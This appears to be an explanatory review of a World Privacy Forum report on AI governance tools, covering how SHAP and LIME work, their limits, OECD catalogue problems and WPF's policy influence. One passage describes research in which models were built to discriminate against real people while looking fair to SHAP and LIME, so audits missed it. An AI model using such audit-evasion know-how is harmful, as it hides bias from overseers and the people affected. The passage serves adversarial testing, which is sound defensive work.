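SHAP explains a single output of a model instead of comparing groups. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the input features, such as income or age, as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

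For feature *i* in a model with *n* features, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of features that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in output from adding *i* to S, and the first bracket is the weight given to that change. The sum runs over every possible S. The result is the average change in output from adding *i*, across every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

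Suppose a model scores loan applicants, and for one of them it gives these outputs:

| Features known | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Age only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If income comes first, it raises the score by 0.30, from 0.20 to 0.50. If it comes after age, it raises the score by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. Income's Shapley value is the average, 0.40. Age adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the score with neither fact about the applicant and the score with both.

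One of Kaye and Dixon's criticisms is that SHAP and LIME both approximate complex models with simpler linear ones. That is true of LIME, but exact Shapley values need no such approximation. The calculation above used the model's real outputs, and the model is not linear, because income matters more when age is known. A common program called Kernel SHAP does fit a linear regression, but only to calculate the values, and it recovers them exactly if it uses every combination of features.

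The criticism is partly right, because SHAP reports one number per feature and so hides how features work together. In the loan example, 0.20 of the score appears only when income and age are both known. SHAP splits that equally between the two features, so a reader who sees only 0.40 and 0.20 can't tell that part of the score depends on knowing both.

### Objections to SHAP

A more serious objection is that the answer depends on which features the modeller counts. Suppose the loan data also has a "salary" column that repeats the income column exactly, so knowing either one is as good as knowing both. If the modeller counts salary as a separate feature, the values change even though the applicant and the model are the same. Income falls from 0.40 to about 0.18, salary also gets 0.18, and age rises from 0.20 to 0.23.

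A careful modeller would remove an exact copy of a feature. But real features, such as income and postcode, usually overlap only in part, so there is no clearly correct choice.

Overlap between features causes another difficulty, because a model normally needs a value for every feature and the program has to fill in the ones it treats as unknown. If it chooses values that fit the known ones, as in the example above, a feature that the model ignores can get credit because it resembles one that the model uses. Filling in the values independently avoids that problem but can give the model implausible combinations, such as a high income and a tiny salary. Each method is legitimate for a different question, but users can misinterpret the results if they don't know which method the software used.

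Computing time also limits SHAP. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features make about a million and 30 make more than a billion. Most software therefore works from a sample. For models built from decision trees, a common type, a faster method gives exact values without trying every combination, which removes much of this objection for them.

People can also misread Shapley values. A Shapley value is an average over the different orders in which features can be added, so it doesn't predict what would happen if something changed. Income's value is 0.40, for example, but without income the score falls by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30, if age remains known.

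Kaye and Dixon cite a study in which many data scientists could not accurately describe what SHAP values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. This appears to be *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 paper by Kaur and colleagues, who observed 11 data scientists using such tools and surveyed 197. Few could correctly describe the tools' charts, and many trusted the tools too much. These findings do not show that the values themselves are wrong, and clearer charts or better training might help. But they matter for governance tools, because officials and auditors will often have less statistical training than these participants.

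SHAP is also widely used. Kaye and Dixon cite interviews from 2020 with people at 30 organisations, who said they most often explained models with measures of feature importance. Shapley values were the most common of these measures.

### How LIME works, and why its answers vary

LIME, which dates from 2016, works in five steps:

1. The user picks a case, such as one rejected loan application.
2. The program makes many altered copies of it at random, for example with a different income or age.
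3. It runs the model on each copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted results. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

The idea is that even a complicated curve looks almost straight close up. Kaye and Dixon object that the copies are random, so a second run on the same case will give a different explanation. This is their other overstatement, because a second run may differ, as two polls of the same voters may, but the user can prevent this by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Using four times as many copies also roughly halves the random error, though it requires running the model four times as often.

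These measures do not make the explanation correct. A fixed seed only repeats the same answer, good or bad. The user must also decide how close a copy has to be to count as similar. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who earns more than $50,000, and the applicant earns $60,000. If the copies all earn between $55,000 and $65,000, the model approves every one, and income seems not to matter. If they earn between $30,000 and $90,000, income seems decisive. Both explanations accurately describe the cases LIME examined, and using a larger sample would not show which one the applicant should get.

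People can also deliberately manipulate explanations from SHAP and LIME to make a model look better than it is.

### Disagreement among experts, and large language models

Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether complex models can be explained at all. Some researchers they cite would use models simple enough to understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. Others think that talk of mysterious models is exaggerated and that more openness from developers would remove much of the difficulty. Still others find SHAP useful but warn that it can lead to wrong conclusions if people apply it badly.

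A developer looking for errors can treat an explanation from SHAP or LIME as a clue and check it with further tests, but a person who has been refused a loan usually can't check it and may take it as the bank's actual reason.

SHAP and LIME are harder to apply to large language models, because the input may be thousands of words long and the output is text, not a single number. Before using either method, someone has to turn the output into a number, such as the probability of a particular answer, and divide the input into pieces that the program can remove. A prompt of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of sentences, too many for an exact Shapley calculation. Removing sentences can also leave text that makes little sense, and the model's response to that text may be poor evidence of how it handles the original prompt.

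Researchers have adapted the methods to this setting. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that converts the generated text into numbers and examines large sections of the input before smaller ones. *SPEX* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) looks for pieces of the input that matter in combination, which ordinary SHAP values don't show. Earlier methods for finding such combinations could handle about 20 pieces, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

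Both approaches can help show which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. For example, an auditor could use them to check whether an applicant's name affects a model's summary of their job application. They do not show how the model processed the name internally.

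## What did the report recommend, and what effect have it and WPF had on AI policy?

Kaye and Dixon asked whoever publishes a governance tool to test it, explain where it works and disclose who paid for it. They did not ask governments to ban the four-fifths rule, SHAP or LIME. The OECD agreed with their concerns, but in early 2026 its catalogue still listed SHAP and LIME without a warning. WPF has taken part in a good deal of AI policy-making since 2018, but there is little evidence that its work on governance tools has changed an official text.

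### Documentation for each tool

Kaye and Dixon want every tool to come with the kind of information buyers expect from other products. This would include the tool's developer and release date, the results of any tests, and where people should and should not use it. It would also include how difficult and expensive the tool is to use, what happens to users' data, what has changed between versions, and how to complain.

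The statement about where to use a tool would do the most to prevent off-label use. For IBM's Disparate Impact Remover, it might explain that the method derives from a US hiring guideline, that it alters data instead of testing for discrimination, and that US employers who use it on employment tests may break the law. An official in Chile or Singapore could then quickly learn what Kaye and Dixon had to find in a toolkit's documentation and a 2015 paper.

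Publishers would also disclose who financed the tool, which company donated it and who can change its source code. This matters because, as VentureBeat pointed out, companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the tools and also build many of the AI systems that the tools measure. Disclosure takes little work, though it would not make a biased tool fair. Test results take more, because someone has to run the tests.

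### How a test might work

For testing, Kaye and Dixon suggest starting with ISO 9001, a widely used international standard for managing quality. It includes a cycle of four steps, plan, do, check and act, which an organisation repeats to improve a product. They list possible tasks for each step but do not work through a case. For a program that flags an employer when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's, the cycle could go like this:

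1. Plan: The testers decide to simulate fair employers, which give every applicant the same 50% chance of a job. They set a pass mark: the program may wrongly flag no more than 5% of these employers.
2. Do: They run the program. With 50 applicants in each group, it wrongly flags about 26% of the employers and fails. With 200 in each group, it flags about 3% and passes.
3. Check: Outside reviewers examine the test itself and notice that it covered only employers that hire half of their applicants. When employers hire one in ten, the program wrongly flags about 45% of them, even with 200 applicants in each group.
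4. Act: The publisher releases the results in plain language, warns against using the program when there are few hires, and perhaps adds a test of statistical significance. Then the cycle starts again.

Some versions of the cycle use "study" instead of "check" for the third step. The Deming Institute, which promotes the ideas of the quality-control pioneer W. Edwards Deming, prefers "study" because "check" suggests only deciding whether a change succeeded. In the example, that kind of check would have led to the program's approval for groups of 200.

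Kaye and Dixon also recommend adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a tool fail. They cite a 2020 paper by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. As a result, the tools' explanations hid the discrimination. Ordinary testing on models that weren't designed to fool these tools would probably have missed this weakness.

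ISO 9001 covers how an organisation manages quality, not what a particular product must achieve, a limit that Kaye and Dixon do not discuss. A developer could follow the standard faithfully and still publish a metric that measures the wrong thing.

### Does the metric match the policy?

Their other suggestion, measurement modelling, deals with that problem by separating what a policy aims at from the number used to measure it, then checking how well the two match. Abigail Jacobs, a researcher whom Kaye and Dixon interviewed, had proposed the method with Hanna Wallach to find gaps in measures of fairness.

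Suppose the policy is that equally qualified applicants should have an equal chance of being hired. Among 100 women and 100 men who apply, 60 women and 40 men are qualified, and the employer hires 40 qualified people from each group. The ratio of selection rates is 1, but every qualified man gets a job while a third of the qualified women do not. The simulation above could not show this flaw because it treated all applicants as equally qualified.

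Kaye and Dixon give the example of two hiring systems that predict applicants' personalities. Rhea and colleagues audited both and found them too unstable to count as valid tests. One often gave the same CV a different score when it was a PDF instead of plain text. Such a score would not help a policy that asks employers to assess character, however carefully the company documented it.

### What they asked of the OECD and NIST

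Kaye and Dixon adapted a 2021 OECD framework into a longer entry form for the OECD catalogue. Under its ten headings, an entry would include basic facts such as a tool's name, type and cost, along with the context of use, case studies, user reviews, security measures, a data policy and any commercial interests. It would also have to say whether the tool is valid and reliable for its policy goal, so an entry on SHAP would have to mention at least some of the criticism.

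Kaye and Dixon urged the OECD to bring governments and other groups together and turn its framework into good practice for anyone who publishes tools or catalogues. They asked NIST to create a setting where people could gather evidence about the tools, and to recommend how to develop, evaluate and use them. They wanted the two bodies to convene others and seek consensus, not to set the rules alone, so Biometric Update's headline, *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard setting*, slightly overstated their proposal.

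### What the recommendations leave open

Kaye and Dixon say that developers can test a tool before release and that publishers, users or researchers can test it afterwards, but do not require any particular group to do so. They also want publishers to state the cost of validating a tool, but do not say who should pay it. IBM could afford thorough tests of AI Fairness 360, but the volunteers behind a small free tool might withdraw it rather than pay for testing.

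The recommendations do not propose a pass mark or say what should happen to a tool that fails. Under them, testers choose the cut-off points. In the first simulation, a limit of 5% false alarms would require about 160 applicants per group and a limit of 1% about 270, so whoever sets the limit decides which employers can use the program.

Kaye and Dixon present their ideas as a starting point because there is so little evidence about governance tools. That is a fair reason to leave out a universal pass mark, since a sensible limit depends on the use, but a weaker reason for not saying who should pay.

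In comments to the US government in 2023 and 2025, WPF pointed to voluntary consensus standards, which interested groups negotiate under federal rules. The Food and Drug Administration has used such standards for medical devices for more than 20 years. A similar process could settle who sets a pass mark, but it would not resolve the question of money.

### The OECD's reply and later changes

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, answered the criticism in an interview that Andrews reported in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. She said that the OECD knew of the concerns and agreed with them, but that it could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend the entries. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems, and was taking feedback on how to test particular methods, such as SHAP and LIME, by trying to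 break them.

Perset's answer leaves a disagreement about what a catalogue is for. Kaye and Dixon think a host is responsible for making sure its tools are fit for purpose, while the OECD treats the catalogue more like a noticeboard. The OECD's approach is defensible, because checking hundreds of tools would be expensive and would leave many useful ones unlisted. But officials may still take the OECD's name as a recommendation, so the catalogue needs clear warnings.

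The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is confusing about whether its tools are vetted. According to its account of the submission process, OECD staff vet entries for accuracy and objectivity. But according to the disclaimer at the foot of the same page, the tools "are not vetted or endorsed". The OECD's *Information Transparency Disclosures* support the disclaimer, stating that the OECD asks contributors to verify their own information and does not independently check it. Perhaps staff review the wording of an entry but not whether the tool works, though few readers would guess that from the word "vet".

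The OECD adds some entries automatically. It collects popular AI projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and ranks them by how many users have starred or copied them. Its explanation gives the threshold as the top 10% in one place and the top 1% in another. ChatGPT then fills in details such as a tool's purpose and intended users, which the OECD says are reviewed later. Popularity is a poor guide to quality here, since it was one reason some data scientists trusted SHAP-based tools they did not understand.

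The entries that Kaye and Dixon criticised still lack the warnings they wanted. In February 2026 the OECD entry on SHAP described it as "theoretically sound" and mentioned no limitations. It also wrongly listed "feature independence" as a desirable property that SHAP satisfies. Independence is an assumption that some versions of SHAP make about the data, and it is often false. The OECD entry on LIME recommended the method for helping people understand and trust decisions in health care, finance and law.

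The entries for SHAP and LIME both showed 18,717 citations, 11,500 GitHub stars and 1,800 copies. The two tools come from different papers and have separate code, so at least one set of figures is almost certainly wrong. In December 2025, the OECD's entry for *IBM AI Fairness 360* advertised more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, but did not mention the four-fifths rule. Nobody had submitted an account of using the tool.

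Some newer entries in the OECD's catalogue are more careful. In the autumn of 2026, the OECD described a Korean record-keeping program as an early-stage product that does not certify compliance with the law. Another entry, for a security checklist, said that the organisation whose list the tool uses had not endorsed it. But the description of a bias-auditing tool for beginners, added in November, did not warn that small samples can give misleading results when the tool compares approval rates between groups.

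It is unclear whether the OECD ever built the reporting system that Perset described. Entries have a link for modifying them, and the OECD's *Contribute your tools and metrics to our catalogue* offers a general contact link, but neither is labelled as a way to report a fault. The catalogue has also begun to include AI standards from the UK's AI Standards Hub, as Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. This makes the standards easier to find but does not test any tool against them.

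Singapore has also expanded AI Verify. In 2024 the foundation that runs it released Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for testing large language models. Moonshot does not address the criticism of AI Verify's SHAP plugin, because it tests a different kind of system.

Neither the OECD nor Singapore appears to have credited *Risky Analysis* with any of these changes, and Perset's reply remains the clearest official response to the report. Some of the other attention came from people involved in the report. Kaye herself wrote the summary that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in January 2024, and the institute's founder, Abhishek Gupta, had reviewed the report before its release.

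### WPF's roles at the OECD, UN and WHO

WPF has better access to the OECD than most charities with two employees. In 2018 Dixon joined the large expert group that helped draft the OECD AI Principles, which member governments adopted in May 2019. She later joined other OECD expert groups, including one on the future of AI, and Kaye joined one on risk and accountability. By March 2025, according to World Privacy Forum (2025), Dixon led the AI work of civil-society groups at the OECD's AI working party. She also sat on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that has merged its work with the OECD's. WPF also took part in the 2024 revision of the principles.

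The OECD principles have had considerable influence. NIST used OECD definitions in its risk framework, and the European Union drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system for its AI Act. But Dixon was one of many experts, and WPF does not identify any wording that she contributed. Kaye and Dixon overstate the legal force of OECD recommendations by calling them customary international law. The recommendations are not binding in themselves, and a rule becomes customary law only when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to.

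WPF co-chairs a UN working group on data governance and legal frameworks for official statistics. It has co-chaired a research network at the World Health Organization (WHO) and advised the board of a WHO health-data partnership. These positions show that international bodies value WPF's expertise, and a co-chair can shape an agenda. WPF has not linked these roles to a particular change in AI policy.

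### How independent was the review?

Andrews reports that Dixon helped create the OECD catalogue that *Risky Analysis* criticises. The report's biography of Dixon lists several OECD roles but not that one. Kaye and Dixon's own entry form would ask a tool's publisher to disclose such a relationship.

The connection to the OECD does not seem to have stopped Kaye and Dixon from criticising the catalogue, since they flagged 15 of its entries, but it may have affected their proposals. They describe the OECD's framework as a potential model for others and ask the OECD to take on a larger role. A critic with no ties to the OECD might have asked whether it should host tools it cannot check. Or they may simply have judged that improving an existing catalogue was easier than replacing it.

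A similar issue arises with Cristina Pombo Rivera, who reviewed the report while coordinating the Inter-American Development Bank programme whose toolkit it flagged. Kaye and Dixon disclosed both roles. They describe the programme gently, stressing that it does not present its tools as infallible. But they still counted its toolkit among the seven, so there is no sign that she softened the main finding.

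Asking the people behind a tool to correct factual mistakes is good practice, but it would have been better to separate that task from the review of the whole report. WPF also has an institutional interest in its recommendations, because it belongs to some of the bodies it wants to do more. It does not name all its donors.

### Comments to the US government

Comparing WPF's submissions to the federal government with the final texts gives a more direct test of its influence. The first submission concerned draft rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, on federal agencies' own use of AI. On 3 December 2023, twelve days before the release of *Risky Analysis*, World Privacy Forum (2023) asked OMB to require documentation for the tools that agencies use to assess AI. It also wanted agencies to thoroughly examine methods based on the four-fifths rule,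 SHAP or LIME and possibly stop using them as measures, which was a stronger request than any in the report.

Other parts of the comments drew on WPF's older work on privacy. WPF asked for public notices to disclose when agencies use commercial sources such as data brokers. It also suggested that an agency's privacy and AI officers work together on assessments and spend more time on riskier systems.

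OMB's final memorandum, issued in March 2024, required agencies to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, look for significant disparities between demographic groups, and stop using systems whose risks they could not reduce enough. But it set no numerical threshold for a disparity and did not mention any of the three disputed measures. The draft already included the rule about stopping, which WPF had praised, so its presence in the final version is not evidence that WPF changed anything. In a summary on its *AI Governance* page, WPF called the memorandum a significant policy shift, particularly on biometrics, but did not claim credit for it.

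WPF wrote to NIST in early 2024, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave the agency new work on AI. It asked NIST to test governance tools and set basic expectations for their documentation. WPF also repeated the case against SHAP and LIME and promised to attach the report and its data. Its comments also covered AI-generated content and standards for developing countries and Indigenous communities.

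In July 2024 NIST published guidance on generative AI and a plan for international work on AI standards, and in November it published a report on AI-generated content. None of these set up the testing programme WPF wanted. The closest match was ARIA, a programme NIST announced in May 2024 to develop ways of testing AI in realistic settings, but it evaluates AI systems, not the tools others use to evaluate them.

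WPF also joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up in February 2024 to involve companies, researchers and civil-society groups in its work. The consortium had more than 200 members. WPF describes its role there as research but does not name any result it helped produce, so its membership is evidence of access more than of influence.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. In April, OMB replaced the 2024 memorandum but kept some requirements, including testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium continued as the NIST AI Consortium.

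In March 2025, between the revocation and the renaming, World Privacy Forum sent five pages of comments on the new administration's AI Action Plan. It worried that US support for the consortium had weakened, and noted that the consortium had been absent from panels at the Paris AI summit that February. It asked the government to fund the consortium fully, pay for research on governance tools and create a way to test those tools. It also asked for a consensus standard for each AI-enabled medical device, and for research on the tools that monitor such devices for faults.

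The plan, published in July 2025, gave WPF some of what it wanted. It called for better methods of evaluating AI and for the Commerce Department to convene the consortium to develop "new measurement science". It did not propose separate tests for governance tools or a standard for each medical device. The overlap is weak evidence of WPF's influence, because the government received about 10,000 comments, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, and many other groups also supported better evaluation. The plan does not attribute the idea to WPF. It is also not binding, unlike the three executive orders that accompanied it.
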